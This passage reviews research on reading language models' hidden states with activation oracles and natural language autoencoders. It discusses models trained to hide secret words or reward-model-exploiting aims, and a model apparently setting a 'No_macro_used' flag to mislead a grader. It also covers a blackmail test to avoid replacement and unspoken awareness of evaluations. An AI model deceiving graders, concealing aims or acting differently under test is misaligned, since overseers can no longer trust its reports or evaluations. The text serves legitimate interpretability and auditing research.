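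The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target is following an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about how the target behaves. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, which makes up more than half of the total, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the activations. The answers in all three depend on text the target has processed or is about to process, so the oracle gets a lot of training in recovering text.

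Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on information that doesn't appear in any text. They used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, which had no secret word. It named the right word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

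They also built their own version of PersonaQA with shuffled facts. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for an untrained model to about 14 per cent for the oracles of three open models, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The oracles had never learned these facts, so translators can sometimes report knowledge that they themselves lack. The task was easier than the fantasy version because the answers were familiar things such as pizza, and the oracle only had to pick the right one. The targets answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. Such fragile knowledge may limit what any translator could find.

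### Answers that don't depend on the state

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) independently tested the released oracles on Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics. The oracles seemed to reveal what the models were concealing, but they gave comparable or better answers without any activations. The oracles were built from the same family of models and already knew the censored facts.

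Another experiment changed the problem given to the target but kept the text near the activations the same. The target received either a complete problem, such as one that stated the length and width of a swimming pool, or a version with key information missing. The researchers took neutral words from its reasoning about the complete problem, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete one. Both times, they asked the oracle whether the target was missing information. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. This suggests that it relied on the words, provided that the activations at those words carry some trace of whether information is missing, which a probe could establish.

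When a target abandoned a line of reasoning, the oracle sometimes identified the cause correctly. In 15 such cases, Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause but kept the words at the point of reading the same. The oracle's answer changed to match the new cause in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before the point of reading.

Oracles did better on tasks close to their training. When given four possible reasons for a change of direction, an oracle chose the correct one 66 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a language model given only the words at that point. The test had only 15 questions.

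Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce oracles' reliance on text by changing the training questions. A language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle had to answer it from the target's activations on the first part. With this and other changes, the average score on a set of tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The improved oracles were less vague but still often invented details.

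### The wording of the question

An oracle can also fail because of how someone phrases the question. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts. Jo selected 16 of these and gave an oracle the activations from the very words in which the model stated its recommendation. This should have been easy:

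| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The activations were identical each time. A researcher who tried only the first question might have concluded that the activations did not contain the answer.

The third question names both options, so the oracle could sometimes be right by guessing. Jo checked this by asking the same question about activations from unrelated texts, such as recipes and arithmetic. The oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 clear responses, so its 11 correct answers of "walk" went against its usual guess. An answer of "drive" would be much weaker evidence that it was reading the activations. In six further cases where the model recommended driving, the oracle answered "drive" in only three.

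Jo then asked the oracle the third question about activations from just before the recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases, including five of the six in which the model went on to recommend driving. Perhaps the model leaned towards walking until late in its reasoning, but six cases are too few to be confident of that.

### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make it less accurate. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, including "leaf" and "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each version's activations. Among the models that gave hints freely and had trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the hidden word 94 per cent of the time. The rate was 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model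 with a different secret and 35 per cent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

The information was still present, since a probe could identify the word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance. Switching off the adapter in the oracle's middle layers also made the word more likely to appear in its answer. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" but could still report "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

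Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small model trained to favour Italian food and another fixated on military submarines. An oracle built from the first model rarely reported the preference for Italian food, even in other models that had acquired it in different ways, but it detected the fixation on submarines about as well as an ordinary oracle did. The researchers suggest that the oracle learns to ignore the preference, along with everything else that stays constant, because the preference leaves a trace in nearly every training activation but no training answer mentions it.

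An oracle built from a model that already had a harmful habit could therefore miss the same habit. Using an earlier version of the model would avoid this, but Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a habit may develop gradually or during the first stage of training, in which case no clean version exists.

### How sure the oracle is

Oracles give fluent answers whether or not they have found anything, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not trained to express uncertainty. A useful confidence score would be *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five methods of scoring confidence on four oracles, using 20 secret words and 6,000 attempts for each pairing of method and oracle.

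One way to measure the oracle's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. Another, *forced choice*, gives it a list of the 20 possible words and measures the probability it assigns to each. The last two columns of the table below show how often a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Oracle for | Correct, free answer (%) | Correct, forced choice (%) | Stated number | Forced-choice confidence |
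|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 65 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 53 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 59 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43 | 55 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence scores were useless for judging whether their answers were correct. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B gave "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher scores on average when it was wrong.

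Forced choice worked much better than free answers, and it also showed that the oracles had information their free answers left out. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. Many were "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, the oracles picked the right word under forced choice.

Someone looking for an unknown aim has no list of candidates. The best alternative was to ask the same question 20 times and use the share of matching answers as the measure of confidence. Bauer and colleagues used a similar filter on secret words, keeping an answer only when at least eight of ten attempts agreed. Precision rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases passed. Checking for agreement works here because wrong answers tend to vary, so it would not catch an answer that the oracle repeats from its own knowledge,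 such as the censored facts about China.

### The auditing game

In an *auditing game*, researchers plant a hidden aim in a model and test whether an investigator can discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to test NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Those researchers first trained it on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

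Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for this model on ordinary text that included none of the invented documents. As training progressed, the NLA's descriptions mentioned biased reward models more often, and some named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was unrelated.

An AI investigator then tried to find the root cause of the model's behaviour, and could succeed with only conversations and the NLA. In a typical success, it asked the model for a recipe, noticed that the recipe included chocolate, and read NLA descriptions that identified this as one of the "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not reliably help. The NLA helped the investigator connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but not find many more of them.

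The text used to train the NLA did not include the Oxford study, but the NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor both started as copies of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these starting weights had "implicit knowledge" of the documents.

A description that mentions the study therefore has two possible explanations. The activation may have represented the study, and the verbalizer reported it. Or the activation may have represented only chocolate in a recipe, and the verbalizer added the link to the study from its own training data. The second explanation resembles the PersonaQA experiment in which the verbalizer had learned the same facts as the target.

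The choice of layer offers some evidence for the first explanation. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer were simply adding knowledge from its weights whenever it recognised a bias, these NLAs should have mentioned reward models too. Earlier research also found features for reward-model bias in the middle of the network but not at the later layer. The blind spots in activation oracles also support this explanation, since they show that a translator may not mention something even when the knowledge is in its weights. None of this is conclusive, because the researchers trained each NLA separately, and oracles have a different training objective.

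Under the grading rules, an investigator won by showing that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon, and the researchers extended those rules to accept evidence from the model's internals. A mention of the study could therefore have counted towards a win even if it came from the verbalizer's own weights.

The experiment still succeeded as an audit. The verbalizer inherited any knowledge of the study from the audited model, so the investigator found out something true about what that model had learned in training, without access to its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe this as drawing out the model's latent knowledge, which is fair under either explanation. But knowledge stored in a model's weights isn't necessarily present in its hidden state at a given moment, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model's state contained the Oxford study while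 it was writing the recipe.

Two changes to the experiment would help to decide. One is to start the NLA from a version of Haiku that had never read the documents. The other is to use that version as the target:

| Verbalizer starts from | Activations come from | What a mention of the study would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary model | ordinary model | chance or a general association |
| ordinary model | audited model | the activations carry it |
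| audited model | ordinary model | the verbalizer supplies it |
| audited model | audited model | either source |

The reported audit used the last combination.

### Controls that separate the sources

In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the second combination with secret words. They applied the released NLAs for four open models, without further training, to copies of those models that had each been trained to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". All the copies of each model read the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions included the word that copy had been trained to conceal 12 to 25 per cent of the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time.

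In the earlier formula, x, q and K stayed the same and only W changed, so the difference must have come through the activations. This is strong evidence that an NLA can report something that is neither in the text nor specific to its own weights. However, a model trained to hint constantly at one common word may carry an unusually strong trace of it. Subtler knowledge, such as the origin of a bias, could be harder to read.

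Most experiments cannot change the target's knowledge so neatly, but each rival source suggests a control.

| Control | What changes | Expected result if the translator reads the target's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | a model gets the text instead of the activation | it does worse than the translator |
| No activation | the translator gets only the question | the score falls to the level of guessing |
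| Mismatched activations | the activation comes from another target that read the same text | the answer follows the new target |
| Translator without the knowledge | the translator has never learned the answer | the answer stays correct |
| Positive control | the activation has known contents | this wording of the question retrieves them |

A text-only baseline is fair only if it gets all the text that could have influenced the activation. When Jakkli and colleagues gave a language model only the few words at which the oracle was reading, the model explained none of 181 changes of direction. When they added the user's prompt, it explained 51. Testing the baseline without the prompt would have made the oracle look much more impressive.

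Running the translator without the activation tests whether its answers come from the question or from its own knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a workshop version of the work by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends this as a standard check. The check is simple when the oracle has to name a secret word, because without activations its input is the same for all 20 words and it can be right at most one time in 20. On other tasks the result is harder to interpret, because the oracle was never trained on inputs without activations and may behave oddly when given them.

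Mismatched activations avoid this problem only if they come from the same text. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation for a text about Alice with one for a text about Bruno, and the answer changes from Alice's country to Bruno's. This shows that the translator used the activation, but it may have read only the name and supplied the country from its own knowledge. To rule that out, the text has to stay the same while the target's knowledge changes.

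It is hard to find a good translator that lacks the target's knowledge, because an unrelated model may read the target's activations poorly. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six kinds of fact, while Llama scored between 0.41 and 0.84 on its own. A copy of the target from before it learned the fact is usually better, if one exists.

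Positive controls matter most when a translator finds nothing. Jo's results show that each wording needs its own control, and the blind spots show that success with "moon" is little evidence of success with "leaf". Results also depend on how researchers read the answer. On one task, an oracle had to detect whether a model was giving in to a user's opinion. It tended to answer "No" whatever the activation, so its accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. When Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", it separated the two kinds of case with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

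Li and colleagues also propose a test that requires no secret words or invented people. Researchers would look for questions that the target and the translator answer differently after reading the same text, perhaps because one has more recent training data. If the translator gives its own answer without the activation but gives the target's answer when it receives the activation, even when the target is wrong, that answer probably came from the activation.

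## Whether the translated content caused the behaviour

A translation can correctly report information in an agent's hidden state and still not explain what the agent did, as with the step count in car A's memory. To find out which information an agent uses, researchers have to change that information and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which studies agents that invent their own codes, describes two conditions for communication. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent that receives a message shows *positive listening* if the message makes it behave differently than it would with no message.

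The researchers trained pairs of agents on simple games in which both players choose an action and a table of payoffs determines their rewards. Both agents could see the whole table, which changed every round, and they sent each other symbols before acting. In one example, an agent clearly signalled its next action, so a translator could have produced an accurate dictionary with entries such as "I will choose the first action".

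The partners hardly ever used these messages. Changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice 89.3 per cent of the time in games with two actions per player, and 99.9 per cent of the time in games with eight. An agent could predict its partner's choice about as well from the payoff table as from the messages.

Lowe and colleagues then replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, so that no message could help any agent during training. The statistical link between an agent's original messages and its own actions was about as strong as when messages arrived intact (0.198 compared with 0.202). The link existed because the same layers of the network produced both the messages and the actions. It fell to 0.028 when separate networks produced them. Hidden-state messages between language models also come from the layers that produce the sender's behaviour,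 so they are likely to contain information about the sender even if no receiver uses it.

A measure of listening has to compare what the receiver did with what it would have done after a different message. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for influence of this kind. For a message m, a receiver's action a, its situation s and its memory u, the influence is

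D( p(a | m, s, u) ‖ p(a | s, u) ),

where D is the KL divergence. The second distribution is the average over all the messages the sender might have sent, weighted by how likely each was.

Suppose car B sends one of two vectors equally often. Car A waits 90 per cent of the time after the first and 10 per cent after the second, so on average it waits half the time. The first vector has an influence of 0.53 bits. If A is far from the junction and keeps driving whichever vector it receives, the influence is zero. In the games that Jaques and colleagues studied, an agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. A reader could not tell from a full transcript of translated messages which few had affected behaviour.

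The situation has to stay fixed in this comparison. Lowe and colleagues point out that if the best response to a message varies between situations, its effects can cancel out in an average over them, even though the receiver responds to the message every time. They also warn against testing for communication by switching the channel off, because a network may fail only because it has never received an empty message, even if the usual messages contained nothing useful.

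### An audit of messages between language models

Interlat's success rates left open whether the receiver responded to the content of the vectors or merely to their presence. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, examined this question for LatentMAS, a system in which one language model passes its key-value cache to another. They kept the receiver and its prompt the same and changed only the message:

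- The *current message* is the one the sender produced for the problem at hand.
- An *other-example message* comes from the same sender and has a similar length, but the sender produced it for a different problem in the same test.
- A *self-generated message* comes from the receiver itself, using the same amount of computation.
- In the last condition, the receiver gets no message.

They used these conditions to define five measures:

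| Measure | Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | current message with a fact about the sender | whether the message reveals that fact, such as whether the sender's answer is right |
| Positive listening | current message with none | whether a message changes the receiver's predictions |
| Causal influence | current with other-example message | whether the receiver's predictions depend on which message it gets |
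| Content-attributable gain | current with other-example message | whether the right content improves accuracy |
| Self-substitution gap | current with self-generated message | whether a separate sender improves accuracy |

The overall effect of a message on accuracy splits into two parts. If U is the share of correct answers,

U(current) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(current) − U(other)].

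The first bracket is the effect of a message made for the wrong problem. The second is the gain from having the right one.

On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, messages lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 1.00 percentage point. This small net change combines two larger, opposing effects. Messages for the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content added back 5.17. Both effects were statistically distinguishable from zero.

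| Test and model | Overall effect | Wrong message instead of none | Right message instead of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the larger model kept about four fifths of its improvement when the message was about a different problem. An overseer who read an accurate translation of the right message and then saw the receiver succeed could easily overestimate how much the content helped.

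The split does not perfectly separate presence from content, because a message about another problem has content of its own. That content might mislead the receiver, which could explain some of the 6.17-point loss. The samples were also small, with 40 to 100 problems per table row. The 6.67-point gain from the right content on MATH-500 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.42 to 12.50.

Useful content does not have to come from another agent. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did 2.00 points worse with the sender's messages than with its own, though the difference could be due to chance. But on MATH-500, Qwen3-8B did 10.00 points better with the sender's messages. Zhang and Emu also found that a message could greatly change the receiver's first predicted token without improving its accuracy.

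### A channel trained to carry facts

Content had a much larger effect in experiments with diffusion language models, which start with masked text and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, trained adapters to compress one agent's hidden state into four vectors and pass them to another. The answer to an artificial task depended on a chain of two to four facts split between the agents. The receiver answered correctly 8.6 per cent of the time without a message, 72.9 per cent with the right message and 9.3 per cent with a message from another example.

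The researchers then changed a fact that only the sender had. The receiver's answer changed in 89.4 per cent of cases, and it matched the new fact in 72.9 per cent. So in at least 16.5 per cent of cases, the message affected the answer, but the new answer did not match the new fact.

A larger model, Dream-7B, followed the facts more reliably. One agent knew which of ten codes it needed, and the other had the list of codes. When the researchers replaced a code in the list, the first agent gave the new one every time. On science questions with the supporting facts split between two agents, accuracy was 72.6 per cent without messages, 80.8 per cent with the right messages and 46.8 per cent with messages from other questions. Wrong messages were worse than none, which makes it more plausible that misleading content explains part of the loss on GSM8K.

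Training may account for much of the contrast with LatentMAS. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), an audit of key-value caches passed between agents, suggests that example-specific content is most likely to matter in channels trained for communication. Gazzaev and colleagues trained their adapters separately for each task, with supervision. But they also gave the sender facts that the receiver needed and could not see, while the receivers in the LatentMAS audit could produce useful messages for themselves. The two studies therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from training.

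### Editing a translation to steer the model

Gazzaev and colleagues observe that nobody has to translate the vectors to establish that their content affects the answer. To test a translation, however, the change has to be made through its words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with NLAs, in the way that Šekrst and Geld later proposed for disputed claims. They edited a description, subtracted the reconstruction of the original text from that of the edited text, and added the difference Δ to the target's activation h at the same token. This technique, called *steering*, replaces h with

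h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the original activation.

The researchers first tried this on the couplet about the carrot. At the end of its first line, the NLA's description indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

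The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the activation entirely with one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 when they used the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions at the token that closed the formula, so that they said even numbers were penalized. They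 averaged the resulting differences over five descriptions and added the average only at that token.

The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. Since the edit concerned the reward and not the answer, the result suggests that this part of the state affected the choice. But the behaviour was sensitive to the size of the reward and to small details of the prompt, and the experiment does not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

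Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. This would still connect the state to the choice, but it would not show whether the state was a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, because the same steering could affect any of them.

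Because the formula divides Δ by its own length, an edit that barely changed the reconstruction pushes the model as hard as one that changed it greatly. Steering can therefore work even if the original activation only weakly represented the edited claim. Reporting the length of Δ alongside the change in behaviour would help reveal such cases.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shows that steering may require little of a translation. Vitenko trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B and applied it at 35 points in one mathematical solution where the model was about to question its work. Each description ended with a prediction of the next text. Vitenko replaced that prediction with a fixed passage about continuing the calculation, averaged the 35 resulting differences, and added the average at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems. On GSM8K, the model generated 45.8 per cent fewer tokens, and accuracy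 fell by only 0.82 points.

The descriptions did not have to be accurate for this to work. One, from a nearly identical repeat of the procedure, quoted a sentence that was not in the solution. The NLA's FVE was only 0.304 on reasoning text, compared with 0.632 on web pages and chats. Vitenko says the results do not show that the descriptions were needed, because the experiments did not test the same edit on generic handwritten text. The wording of an edit also did not reliably predict its effect. Reversing the direction made the model express more doubt, but a direction built from an edit that predicted doubt did not.

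### Corroboration by other methods

Steering through an NLA still relies on its reconstructor, so independent evidence is valuable. Šekrst and Geld use an earlier experiment as their standard, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model represented Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The proposed explanation had predicted this change, and a different answer could have proved it wrong.

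The two investigations of Opus 4.6 described earlier only partly met this standard. In the Russian conversation, changing "vodka" to "champagne" showed that the word wasn't essential, and the faulty training data explains how the model could have learned to guess a user's native language and reply in it. Neither check removed the reference to Russian from the hidden state to see whether the model would then answer in English.

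In the rigged-tool case, the attribution graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 91, like the model's own answer of 491. This feature was active while the model read the problem. Another feature, for numbers ending in 92, was active at the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, but the first contributed more. This supports the NLA's account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't settle what the mentions of deception meant.

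Motives are harder to corroborate. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script despite an instruction not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". According to the NLA's descriptions, the variable was a trick to mislead a grader. The model's visible output contained no such reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up with the experiment on even numbers, but it used Opus 4.6 and a toy task, so it cannot confirm the motive in the original case.

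Some causal claims may not be readable from any single state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test in which Qwen3-8B read 31 multiple-choice questions. A square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the misleading square and ran the model again to see whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to determine this from an NLA's description of the original run.

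Results on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, and the extensions that helped with most other tests did not help. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that NLAs and several other methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour. Rerunning the model with the edited prompt is a more dependable check when researchers can do it.

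### Unspoken awareness of a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise a safety test, which makes the results a poor guide to their behaviour in ordinary use. They don't always say so. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

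NLAs might reveal this awareness. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should strengthen or weaken such a belief and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed to match.

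The researchers translated 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response. If any of the resulting descriptions referred to an evaluation, they counted the whole response as aware of being evaluated. An automatic grader judged the descriptions and agreed with human graders on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4 per cent) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its visible text.

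The researchers also steered the model towards or away from awareness that it was being tested. They built the steering vectors from the difference between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a similar prompt that did not. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the share of flagged responses and steering away lowered it. They examined nine more safety evaluations from an earlier audit, which had used only steering away from awareness. Six had almost no flagged responses before steering, and in the other three the share fell steadily as the steering became stronger.

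The third change made the test prompts more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run an experiment and wanted help with the result. Across 11 evaluations, the rewritten prompts led to an equal or lower share of flagged responses, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

These results give a relative measure of awareness, not the probability that a model believes it is in a test. If one description in a thousand mentioned an evaluation by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, checking 50 tokens per response would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of responses. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer responses than reading the visible text did, and even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit reference to testing did not mention it.

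Šekrst and Geld object that the three experiments show only that some state differs between tests and ordinary use. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looked, or whether it was formatted like a benchmark, would differ in the same way. The objection is strongest for the first and third experiments, where the prompts themselves differed. In the second, the prompts stayed the same, but the steering may have added the idea of testing without making the model believe it was being tested. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts are consistent with this concern. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions could have reflected the topic rather than what the model believed about its own situation.

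### A model that marks its awareness

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a model whose awareness researchers could check. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models, called X100, that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. The researchers then told it that it was an X100 model and recorded how often the symbol appeared:

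| Prompts | No further information | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (user conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The exam questions looked equally artificial in every column, yet the symbol almost disappeared when the model learned that they were not an evaluation. A state that tracked only format would not have changed like this. The same design could help test NLAs. The instructions in the last two columns both mention evaluations, so if the NLAs' descriptions referred to evaluations equally often in those columns, they would probably be reporting the topic. If these references instead rose and fell with the symbol, that would be better evidence that the descriptions reflected the model's view of its situation.

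Without such an instruction, however, the model relied heavily on format. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (a correlation of 0.42), but not on those where it had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour (−0.09). This makes the two interpretations harder to distinguish, since a model may believe it is in a test because the prompt looks artificial.

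The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used methods developed on the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. The scores are medians over four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe reached 0.66 and the best activation oracle 0.63. The Jacobian Lens, which converts an activation into scores for individual words, reached 0.72. All three were close to chance on one set. On another, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.97, so a method could do well there without detecting awareness.

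Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's. They do show that it is much easier for a measure to move in the expected direction on average than to identify awareness in a particular response. The symbol is also an imperfect indicator of awareness. On AgentHarm, a set of tasks that involve using tools, it appeared only 6.3 per cent of the time even when the model had been told it was in an evaluation. A model may also recognise a test only after the point at which researchers read its activations, in which case the activations would not yet show awareness.

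### What a successful edit proves

Suppose a researcher edits one claim in a translation, steers the model with the resulting difference in reconstructed activations, and sees the change in behaviour expected from the claim. This shows that the reconstructor associates the edit with a direction in the model's activations, and that moving along that direction affects behaviour in that context. The researcher could establish only the first of these from the reconstruction score alone.

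Steering can even expose a private code. In the vault example where the NLA swapped "tampering" and "no tampering", it describes the state (0.96, −0.28), in which the predictor has registered no tampering, as "tampering". A researcher changes this description to "no tampering" and expects the predictor to treat the camera as reliable. The reconstructor uses the same swapped meanings, so the edit moves the second number up towards 0.28, and the predictor behaves as if someone had tampered with the camera. The behaviour changes in the wrong direction even though the NLA has a perfect reconstruction score.

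A successful edit supports only the claim that the researcher changed. The other sentences appear in both versions of the description, so most of their effect cancels out when the researcher subtracts one reconstruction from the other. For example, the description of the couplet included the invented line "Wearing my white jacket". The researchers left it in both versions, so the change of rhyme provided no evidence for or against it. They also replaced every mention of "rabbit" at once, which tested the theme of the description rather than any one sentence about it.

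A successful edit does not prove that the model was already using the information. Adding "mouse" can change a rhyme whether or not the model had planned to write "rabbit". To test for the original plan, researchers could remove the information about "rabbit" from the activation without replacing it, then compare the result with removing an unrelated piece of information of the same size. A failed edit is also inconclusive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer, in which case a change at one point could leave enough of the plan intact for the model to follow it.

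Šekrst and Geld recommend that NLA reports separate claims about what a state does from the text that identifies it, and label those claims as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. In an audit, they would keep untested claims out of the record. Intervention tests are practical for a claim about a rhyme, because anyone can see whether the last word has changed. To test a claim that a model is hiding an aim, researchers would first need to work out what the model would do differently without that aim.
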